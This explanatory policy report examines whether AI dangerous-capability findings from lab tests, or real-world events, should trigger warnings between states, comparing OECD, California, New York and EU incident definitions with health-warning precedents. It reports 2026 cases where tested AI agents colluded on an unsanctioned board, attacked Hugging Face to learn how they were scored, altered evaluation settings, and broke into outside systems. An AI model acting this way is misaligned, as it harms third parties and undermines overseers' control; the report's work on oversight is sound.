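# Dangerous AI capabilities found in laboratory tests and real-world events as triggers for warnings between states

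## Laboratory tests, incidents and warnings between states

Governments have standing arrangements to warn each other about dangers that cross borders, such as nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and contaminated food. They are now discussing whether artificial intelligence needs something similar. A notification is an official warning from one state to others or to an international body.

Companies test their AI models before releasing them, and sometimes a test shows that a model can do something harmful that nobody has yet used it to do. A laboratory finding is a dangerous capability that has appeared only in testing and has had no effect outside the test. A real-world event is something that an AI system did, or that someone used it to do, to people or systems outside a test. Anyone drafting a rule on warnings between states has to decide how to handle both. Laboratory findings are harder,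 because the state sending the warning is telling others about harm that has not happened and may never happen.

### Evaluations and capability thresholds

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model's abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. For example, to test whether a model can break into computers, testers might build a small network with no internet connection, put a file on one of the machines, and leave a known flaw in the software that guards it. They give the model a command line and tell it to fetch the file. If it succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, they have measured the ability in a setting where success does no harm. A careful team would then try again with better tools, more time and clearer instructions, because a half-hearted test understates what a model can do. Testers call this effort elicitation. The score alone does not show how likely the model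 is to succeed against a real, defended network.

Because a test score alone does not determine what to do next, developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that should trigger action when a model reaches them. Developers usually start from a plausible scenario in which a model contributes to severe harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, and work back to the abilities it would require. Nine of the twelve AI companies with published safety policies had such thresholds in December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, for example, had two levels. A model at the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needed them during development, whether or not the company planned to release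 it.

So these companies had already accepted in their own policies that a test result can be reason enough to act, but the actions they promised were mostly internal. METR lists nine elements that recur across the policies, including security for the model's weights (the file of numbers a thief would need to run it) and conditions for halting a release, but not notifying foreign governments.

The thresholds also differ between companies. Microsoft described its levels in words, while xAI and the start-up Magic relied on benchmark scores, so two developers could get the same result and only one would conclude that its model had reached a threshold. Regulators have narrowed the differences a little. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree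 to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

### From the developer to other governments

In a hypothetical case, a developer in country A is testing an unreleased model. The testers install a copy of a patient-records program on an isolated machine and tell the model to break into it. The model takes full control of the copy. Hospitals in many countries run the same program. No hospital has lost data, no patient has been harmed, and nobody outside the company knows about the test result.

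The testers have learned that the program has a security hole and that the model can find holes of this kind. The program's maker can patch the hole, and software firms have routine ways of receiving such reports. But the model's ability remains after the patch. If someone steals the model, or another developer builds one as good, hospitals in country B may be exposed through some other hole. Country B's government would want to know about this ability, but there is no established channel for telling it.

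In the simplest case, a test result reaches other states in three steps. The developer runs the test and recognises what the result means. The developer then tells its government, unless the government has already learned of the result by testing the model itself. Finally, that government tells other states.

The message can get lost at each step. A company may never run the relevant test, or may run it without much effort. METR found commitments on elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies. A company that does find something may prefer to keep quiet, because a report could delay a launch or embarrass it. It may also share the conclusion but withhold the details. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, the British MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript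 posted by Byrne as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

A finding that does reach a government may go to a security agency under secrecy terms and stay there. Officials may also choose not to warn other states, because a warning would reveal how advanced their own country's companies are, and because a model that can break into hospital software can probably break into an adversary's systems as well.

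A foreign government can also hear from the developer directly. The Saturday before that hearing, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, pressed the heads of Google DeepMind and the American company Anthropic on what they were seeing in their own research, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That worked for Britain, which has a well-regarded testing institute and leverage with the companies. A smaller country whose hospitals run the same software could not count on having such a conversation.

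### What exists at the end of 2026

In the United States, government testing is voluntary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified method for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the country's signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

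The same order called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

Officials finished the framework in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the framework as cybersecurity assessments that laboratories are free to decline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) noted that the official who announced the tests gave no immediate details of how the government would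 report the results. The next day, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The June order, which is public, includes no arrangement for telling allies, and outsiders cannot check whether the framework does without seeing its text.

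If country A had the American rules, the hospital case might go as follows. The developer could choose whether to ask if its model is a covered frontier model. If it asked and the answer was yes, it could let officials examine the model before outside partners received it. The order also created a clearinghouse, in which companies take part voluntarily, that could help check the flaw and distribute the patch. Rural hospitals are among the operators that the order says should get better access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures would protect hospitals in country A. Hospitals in country B would get the patch if the software's maker issued it there, but their government would hear nothing about the model unless somebody in country A chose to tell it. The order leaves the choice of "trusted partners" open, so a foreign government could perhaps become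 one, but the order does not require this.

Later American steps have not filled this gap. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord under which the companies will work with independent auditors and try to keep their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This accord is also voluntary, or "morally binding", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would introduce federal oversight of frontier AI.

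The Commerce Department's AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This could get findings to the top of the government faster, but it could also make foreign partners less sure that a warning from the centre, or the lack of one, reflects technical judgement alone.

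Britain's AI Security Institute also works by invitation. Burnham has offered companies its help with independent evaluation and made its expertise available to other countries. On 30 November 2026 he proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, as the main AI goal of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for it: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

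The guardrail on openness matters most for warnings. Under it, governments and the public would learn of the dangers from companies that are "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". A developer would have to be open about the hospital finding, but would not have to report it quickly unless someone classed it as an incident. The guardrail also covers only what developers report, and does not require a government that receives such a report to pass it to another government.

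Britain's domestic plans show the same difference in pace. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, including health, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A British hospital that lost its records to an AI-assisted break-in would have to meet that deadline, but that provision would not require a British developer to report that its model had broken into a copy of the same software in a test.

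The Compact is still a proposal, and Burnham told MPs that the principles were the start of a conversation (Byrne's transcript). The institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency, and the summit in Manchester follows in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Ministers want international agreement before a dedicated British AI law (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). A rule on warnings between states could therefore arrive before Britain has a general statute requiring its developers to report what they find.

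The testing institutes were already cooperating in 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Officials in both countries saw the same results without either having to notify the other. That November, nine countries and the European Union set up a network of such institutes, mainly to work on testing methods. Joint tests are probably the easiest way for governments to share findings today, but they inform only the governments that take part and cover only models that developers agree to submit.

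No treaty appears to specifically require one state to tell another about an AI capability found in testing. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024. Its parties agree to exchange relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that emerge in research, but only "as appropriate". The convention sets no capability threshold or deadline for doing so. It also lets states exclude activities that protect their national security, and many governments would put a finding about hacking in that category. Lawyers might try to derive a duty from older rules on cross-border harm, but a government that wanted to stay silent would have many ways to dispute it. The Straits Times reported that Singapore has proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety.

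### The two questions

A state that wants to write a rule therefore has few AI precedents to copy, and it has to settle two questions. The first is whether a laboratory finding alone should trigger a warning. If criminals had used an AI model to shut down hospitals in country B, few people would doubt that country A should share what it knew about the model. In the invented case, the same model has the same ability, but no one has used it.

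The second is when the finding is ready to send. A tester sees the model get into the hospital software once. This is the first signal, the first result suggesting that the model may have reached a threshold, and it might turn out to be a mistake in the test. Some weeks later the team has repeated and reviewed the result and accepts it, which is internal confirmation. Later still the company decides whether to release, restrict or withhold the model, which is the deployment decision. A notice sent after the first signal could alarm a dozen health ministries over a faulty test. One sent at the deployment decision could leave them a few days to protect their hospitals. If the rule requires notice only after an actual release and the company withholds the model, country B never receives a notice, even though someone could still steal the model.

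## Telling a laboratory finding from a real-world event

The hospital case could go four ways. In the version told so far, nothing outside the isolated machine changes, so it is a laboratory finding. In the second, the testers find the next morning that somebody had left the machine connected to the internet. The model never used the connection, but it could have gone on from the copy to a real hospital. This is a near miss, an event that almost caused harm. In the third, the model does use the connection and opens the records of a hospital in country B. This is a breach during testing, a test in which the AI reaches real systems outside the test environment. In the fourth, criminals get hold of the model and lock a hospital out of its own records, which is clearly a real-world event.

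The model has the same ability in all four versions, but the label affects who has to report, how quickly and to whom. If patients died in the fourth version, the laws of California, New York and the European Union could all set a deadline of days or hours. They would usually set no deadline for the first version, and they are least clear about the second and third.

### How four texts define an incident

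The broadest definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. These definitions are not binding, but other rule-makers build on them. In its draft guidance on incident reports, for example, the European Commission (2025) aimed to align EU monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible.

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm has happened. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly" lead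 to such harm. Both have a "serious" category, for harms such as death or irreversible disruption of infrastructure.

Near misses count as hazards under this scheme, and a hazard can arise at any stage of a system's life, including development. The hospital finding would therefore probably qualify, since "circumstance" is broad enough to cover a model with a dangerous ability on a company's servers. Perset and Aranda add that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, not simply AI models in general. A reluctant state could use this to argue that a capable model in a well-guarded laboratory becomes a hazard only when the company plans a release or guards the model badly.

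*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, alongside events that caused harm, and notes that no consensus definition of "incident" had emerged by July 2025. If a treaty used the word without defining it, each state would decide for itself whether near misses were included.

California's definition is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

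- somebody accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

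The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Three of the four kinds require actual harm. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. If a thief copied the hospital model, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody died or was injured. A separate part of the act, which protects whistleblowers, also covers thefts that lead to property damage.

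A test could set off only the fourth kind, and its exemption for evaluations is narrower than it first appears. "This behavior" means the deception. If testers set out to see whether a model would deceive its developer, and it did, the developer has nothing to report. If they were measuring its hacking ability and it deceived the developer along the way, the plain wording would require a report, because the test was not designed to elicit deception, provided that the deception also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers might argue that the exemption covers any adversarial test. The hospital finding falls outside the definition on either reading, because the model did what the testers told it to.

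Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

New York has copied California's definition but shortened the deadline. The final version of the state's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

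The earlier text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was much broader. It defined a "safety incident" to include certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been harmed. These events included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of technical controls. The definition would have covered a breach during testing and perhaps a near miss. It would probably still have left out the hospital finding, because a model that completes the task its testers set has neither acted on its own initiative nor broken through any controls. New York's legislature repealed the definition before it took effect.

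The EU uses the term "serious incident", which requires that some harm has occurred. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines it in point 49 as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance accepts an indirect link, such as when a doctor acts on a faulty AI analysis and the patient is harmed as a result.

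Two reporting duties depend on this definition. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died and two if it has disrupted critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

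The second duty matters more for frontier AI, but its scope is unclear. Article 55 covers models, while the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, so a lawyer could dispute how the two fit together. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that it has no duty to report an incident with an unreleased model. The EU's Code of Practice helps clarify which harms are covered. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, with a first report due within five days.

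### Routes that need no harm

All three jurisdictions also have ways for a government to hear about a danger before it has hurt anyone. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to give the AI Office a model report describing the risks they assessed, the results and the safeguards they chose. The hospital finding ought to appear there. But the report is due when the company puts the model on the EU market, so if the company shelves the model, the AI Office may never receive one.

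The EU's other route does not depend on the developer. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission recruited to advise on the Act, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert." Under the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must name a contact at the provider and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, but must first inform the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat.

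Of the texts compared here, this comes closest to a warning between states about a danger that has not yet caused harm. A single expert body's suspicion can reach 27 governments. But the panel first has to find out about the danger, and outsiders cannot easily see a test result inside a company. The exclusion of models still in development could also be a problem. The panel is also new, and held its first in-person meeting only on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

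California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York will require the same. If the hospital model's developer used it only internally and assessed the risk of that use, a state government could still learn of the finding from the summary.

California's officials may forward incident reports to the federal government, but the provision allowing this does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York's office may, at its discretion, share both the reports and the summaries with "other governmental entities". That phrase could include foreign governments, though a state financial regulator probably would not want to contact them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also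 describes the New York office's power to share incident reports.

| Rule | What triggers it | Would the hospital finding count? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Actual harm | No | None (not binding) |
| OECD hazard | Harm that could plausibly follow | Probably | None (not binding) |
| California, SB 53 | Harm, or deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
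| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| EU serious incident | Actual harm | No | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for the most capable models |
| EU model report | Putting a model on the EU market | Yes, if the company releases the model | By release |
| EU qualified alert | The panel's reason to suspect a concrete risk | Possibly, if the panel learns of it | None |

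Critics say that triggers based on harm act too late. But Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, argues in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) that the broad alternative, the OECD's definition of a hazard, is hard to apply under pressure. Ortega imagines a company that realises its system is about to strengthen an attack on a water treatment plant. The staff on duty may include no expert on cyberattacks or water systems, so they may be unable to say whether the event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm.

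Ortega proposes that before releasing a frontier system, the developer write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. An incident would then be any event that weakens one of the claims. If the developer had claimed that its model could not meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then found a user getting that help, it would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, even if no attack had succeeded. The agency could help contain the threat, investigate the cause and require the company to improve its security.

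Under this definition, a test result could count as an incident, at least for a model already on the market. If the hospital model had been released with a claim that it could not break into such software, the test would have weakened that claim. Ortega limits the proposal to publicly deployed systems but notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

The proposal also gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, because fewer claims mean fewer incidents. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Ortega leaves the question of how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim for later work. If each developer's claims determine what it must report, country B could hear about one company's model but not about another's with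 the same ability.

### The breaches during testing of 2026

Three sets of tests that came to light between July and September 2026 illustrate these definitions. In each, the AI models being tested acted on real people or systems outside the test.

The best-known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with many agents, which are AI models that can operate a computer on their own. The evaluator METR found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, and its main purpose seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026),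 on 19 July five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed evaluation settings.

The break-in was public by 28 July. That day, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that on 2 August the Commission would gain powers to demand access to frontier models, with an evaluation unit of 36 people. The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published in late November.

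The break-in was most likely an incident under the OECD's definitions, which count financial and reputational damage to organisations as harm to property. Under the EU's Article 3(49), it could qualify as a serious incident if the agents had seriously harmed Hugging Face's property or infringed data protection rights, but a break-in alone might not. The Code of Practice fits the case better because it has a separate category for cybersecurity breaches.

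California's definition is harder to apply. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so only the fourth category, deception of the developer, could fit. The agents used an unsanctioned channel, and some changed the settings of their evaluation, which looks like subverting OpenAI's controls. The exemption would probably not apply, since OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking. But someone would still have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques and that their conduct demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would judge both points first. California sued the company in November anyway, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

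The second set of cases involved Irregular, a firm that runs security tests on AI models for their developers. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real outside systems during its tests. Google's model alone entered the systems of three companies. OpenAI said that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test systems with live internet access, although the models had been told they were in a simulation.

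Irregular told the four developers in late July, around two months after the breaches. The companies then went public separately over about seven weeks, with Google last, in mid-September. The timeline comes from Constantin (2026), *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. People following the news would at first have seen what looked like unrelated breakouts at different companies. Irregular later confirmed that they were all one issue.

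Constantin argues that this changes what the breaches mean. If four laboratories had separately lost control of four models, that would be evidence about the models, but one badly configured test environment is a problem with a supplier. A model that behaves aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is doing what the exercise requires. That is partly right, but Anthropic's own review of four incidents, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), judged that the company's models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Both explanations could be true, and the companies whose systems the models entered were equally exposed either way.

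Most of the definitions fit these cases poorly. The OECD's would cover all of them, classing break-ins that did damage as incidents and the others as hazards. California's would probably cover none. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the deception category is hard to apply to Anthropic's models because the company found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents it reviewed. California's reporting duty falls on the developer and begins when the developer discovers the incident. Irregular develops no frontier models, so it had no such duty during the weeks before the developers heard from it. The EU's duties also fall on providers.

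In the third case, the tester was a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute. On 28 July it detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems. It had given agents a cybersecurity challenge, and its investigation found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and its findings were public by 5 August (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

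The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block harmful behaviour, so nothing had escaped in the usual sense. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet, and the institute could not monitor a run as it happened. It thought no real-world harm had resulted. It could not yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, and described its evidence on this as mixed.

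Since no harm followed, the OECD's scheme would class these actions as near misses, which it counts as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* would call them incidents for the same reason. They would not be serious incidents under Article 3(49), and they would not fit easily into California's deception category, which requires deception of the model's developer, because these agents acted against outsiders in a government test. If any of the people or organisations affected were abroad, Britain would have been the state with an event to report to other states, one that its own testers had caused.

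New York's abandoned text would have handled these three cases better. In all of them, models appear to have acted in ways that no user had asked for. Developers would have had 72 hours to report this after learning of it, provided that the conduct gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Ortega's proposal would also have covered the cases if the models were already on the market and their developers had claimed that the models would not attack outsiders.

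### A sorting rule

Words such as "test", "simulation" and "sandbox" describe what the people running an activity meant to do, but they were a poor guide to what happened in the summer's cases. The AI Act's category of "testing in real-world conditions" covers tests that take place outside a laboratory and involve real people. A rule that exempted anything described as a test could therefore exempt much that affects the public. A better rule would be based on where the effects fall, and would require answering three questions in order.

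1. **Did the AI system, or someone using it, affect any person or system outside the test?** If so, it is a real-world event. If it began in a test, the notice should also mark it as a breach during testing, but the deadline should be the same as for any other real-world event.
2. **If not, did something happen that nearly let the effects out?** Examples are a live connection that the model did not use, or an attempt to leave the test environment that the last remaining barrier stopped. That is a near miss.
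3. **If neither, did the test show a dangerous ability?** Then it is a laboratory finding.

The rule depends on what counts as outside the test. A person or system should count as inside only if the tester controls it and set it aside for the test, or if the person or the system's owner agreed to take part. The AI Act's definition of informed consent is a useful model, since it requires that people taking part in real-world testing agree voluntarily after learning about it. If a hospital lets testers probe its live network, the hospital is inside the test, but a supplier whose systems the model reaches from there is outside unless it has also agreed. OpenAI ran the test and owned the research computers but had not set them aside for it, so the events of 19 July would count as a breach, though one with no victim abroad.

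Harm is recorded separately and should affect the notice's urgency but not its label. Under this rule, the British institute's case is a breach during testing with no known harm, even though the institute had allowed the internet access. The label would also not depend on whether the models thought they were in a simulation. That could be useful to report, but investigators need a long time to establish it, and it may never become clear.

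An episode can also need two entries. When a model breaks into a company during a test, the intrusion is a real-world event, and the company needs help with it. Other states may also want to know that the model is capable of such an intrusion. This is the same kind of information as a laboratory finding, and it still matters after the company has repaired the damage.

The rule handles theft poorly. If someone steals the hospital model, the model has not yet affected anyone, so the case would still count as a laboratory finding under the three questions. But Country B is much worse off, because an unknown party now has the ability. Drafters should therefore make the theft of a model with a known dangerous ability a separate trigger, without California's requirement that someone be hurt first.

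## How other warning systems treat a danger found before harm

Rules for health officials, reactor operators, software makers and drug companies have long covered dangers found before they hurt anyone. The rules differ on whether the finding alone is enough to require a warning. The International Health Regulations and the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents oblige states to warn each other. The software and drug rules mainly cover an earlier step, in which a company tells a government.

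### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations require 197 states to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about health events that could become international emergencies. Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005, after the SARS outbreak, to cover events of any kind instead of a few named diseases. The definition of an event includes "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", which could apply to a danger that has made nobody ill.

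Officials decide what to report with a flow chart called Annex 2. In its latest form, in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), it works as follows:

1. If the event is a case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, the state must notify WHO. One patient is enough.
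2. If the event involves a disease on a second list, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague and yellow fever, officials go on to four questions. They do the same for any other event of possible international concern, including one with an unknown cause.
3. The questions are whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.
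4. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO.

National authorities should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and they must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment, regardless of when the first patient fell ill. If they know too little to answer the four questions, they should consult WHO, which generally does not share this information with other states unless the danger grows or starts to spread. If WHO hears a rumour from another source, it can ask the state concerned, which has 24 hours to give a first reply.

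The 2024 amendments took effect for most states in September 2025. They kept the four questions but required officials to apply them to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. They also created a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". Even after COVID-19, member states rejected a proposed public "early action alert" for events short of an international emergency, and a proposal for a similar alert for AI would probably meet similar resistance. Eleven states, including the United States, have rejected the amendments, though seven of them did so only because their parliaments must approve first.

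Some of the guidance on the four questions would suit a laboratory finding, because an event can count as serious if it poses a significant risk "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified". The hospital model would probably get three yeses, since the potential harm is serious, the ability is unexpected and the same software runs in many countries. But so would almost every new model with strong hacking skills, and a test that gives a yes at each major release would not help anyone decide whether to notify. The guidance on trade and travel also lists requests for information from foreign officials or international media, so a leak could help make a finding notifiable.

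A procedure that relies on judgement works only if officials in different countries judge alike. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested whether they do in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), a study that WHO funded and published in its *Bulletin*. They sent ten short invented cases to the national offices that handle notifications, and 142 of 193 offices replied between November 2009 and January 2010. For each case, the office answered the four questions and said whether WHO should be told. Seven public health experts judged the same cases, and the researchers used an answer as the standard if at least five of them gave it.

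The experts thought five cases needed a notification and four did not, and they could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. For the five notifiable cases, a median of 82% of offices agreed with the experts. For the other four, the median was 51%, about what chance would produce. The typical office correctly identified four of the five notifiable cases but only two of the four others. The researchers did not see this as a major problem as long as there were few notifications.

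The offices agreed when the answer was obvious, as with drinking water heavily contaminated by arsenic. They split on whether a moderate rise in dengue cases was serious, and the researchers thought that only a numerical threshold would produce full agreement. The offices disagreed most about the risk of international spread, which accounted for five of the ten occasions when fewer than 60% of them gave the same answer to a question. Nearly two thirds of offices broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once.

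The study measured what officials say on paper, and some may have leaned towards notifying because it seemed the responsible answer. In practice, WHO was receiving too few early reports at the time. A WHO audit found that the national offices were not yet a major source of early information, and Haustein and colleagues suspected obstacles inside countries, such as weak surveillance and politics. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* gives one reason, based on a survey of 133 offices. About a quarter worried that early contact with WHO's country and regional offices might alarm their own government unnecessarily, and almost as many worried about alarming WHO. Fewer had these worries about contacting their counterparts in neighbouring countries (15% and 11%), so officials may find it easier to talk to a colleague across the border than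 to WHO.

The comparison with AI is weakest for the four diseases that always require a notice. They can work as automatic triggers because WHO publishes case definitions, and any competent laboratory can test a sample and get the same answer. There is no case definition for "a model that can break into hospital software". Country A also cannot easily send country B a sample, because the sample would be a copy of the model it is worried about. It could instead offer supervised access, like the access the American and British institutes had when they tested Claude together in 2024, but only if the developer agreed.

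### Two dangers found in laboratories

Two cases from the 2010s show how WHO has learned about dangerous viruses that had infected nobody. On 1 July 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a cold room near Washington before a move and found 327 old vials in cardboard boxes. Six were labelled as smallpox virus. WHO had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and restricted the remaining virus to one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia.

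According to the FDA's own review (FDA, 2016), the scientist found the vials at about 12:30 p.m. By 6:35 p.m. a safety official had told the FBI and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The review still criticised the roughly five hours that passed before anybody contacted that official.

WHO learned of the smallpox vials within about a week. Reuters' *US CDC says finds smallpox vials from 1950s in FDA storage room* (2014) said that the CDC had notified it, while Scientific American's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* said that the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose campus housed the cold room, had done so. By then, tests had found smallpox DNA but had not shown whether the virus was alive. The Washington Times (2014) quoted the CDC as promising to invite WHO to watch the vials' destruction if the virus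 was alive, as had happened with earlier finds. Later tests found live virus in two vials. The CDC destroyed the samples in February 2015 while WHO observed, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa had delayed WHO's visit.

The legal basis for telling WHO is unclear. Annex 2 lists a "case" of smallpox, which suggests a patient, and there was none. *Risky Research and Human Health* (Fidler, 2012), a legal analysis of the next case, explains that the limit of two laboratories comes from WHO resolutions, which are not legally binding. But the limit is simple, so anyone who finds smallpox virus anywhere else knows at once that something is wrong, without having to estimate how likely it is to hurt anybody. In this case a clear rule without legal force was enough to get a report to WHO quickly.

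News of the H5N1 experiments reached WHO much less directly. H5N1 is a bird flu that kills about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam told a public scientific meeting that his team had made H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had similar results.

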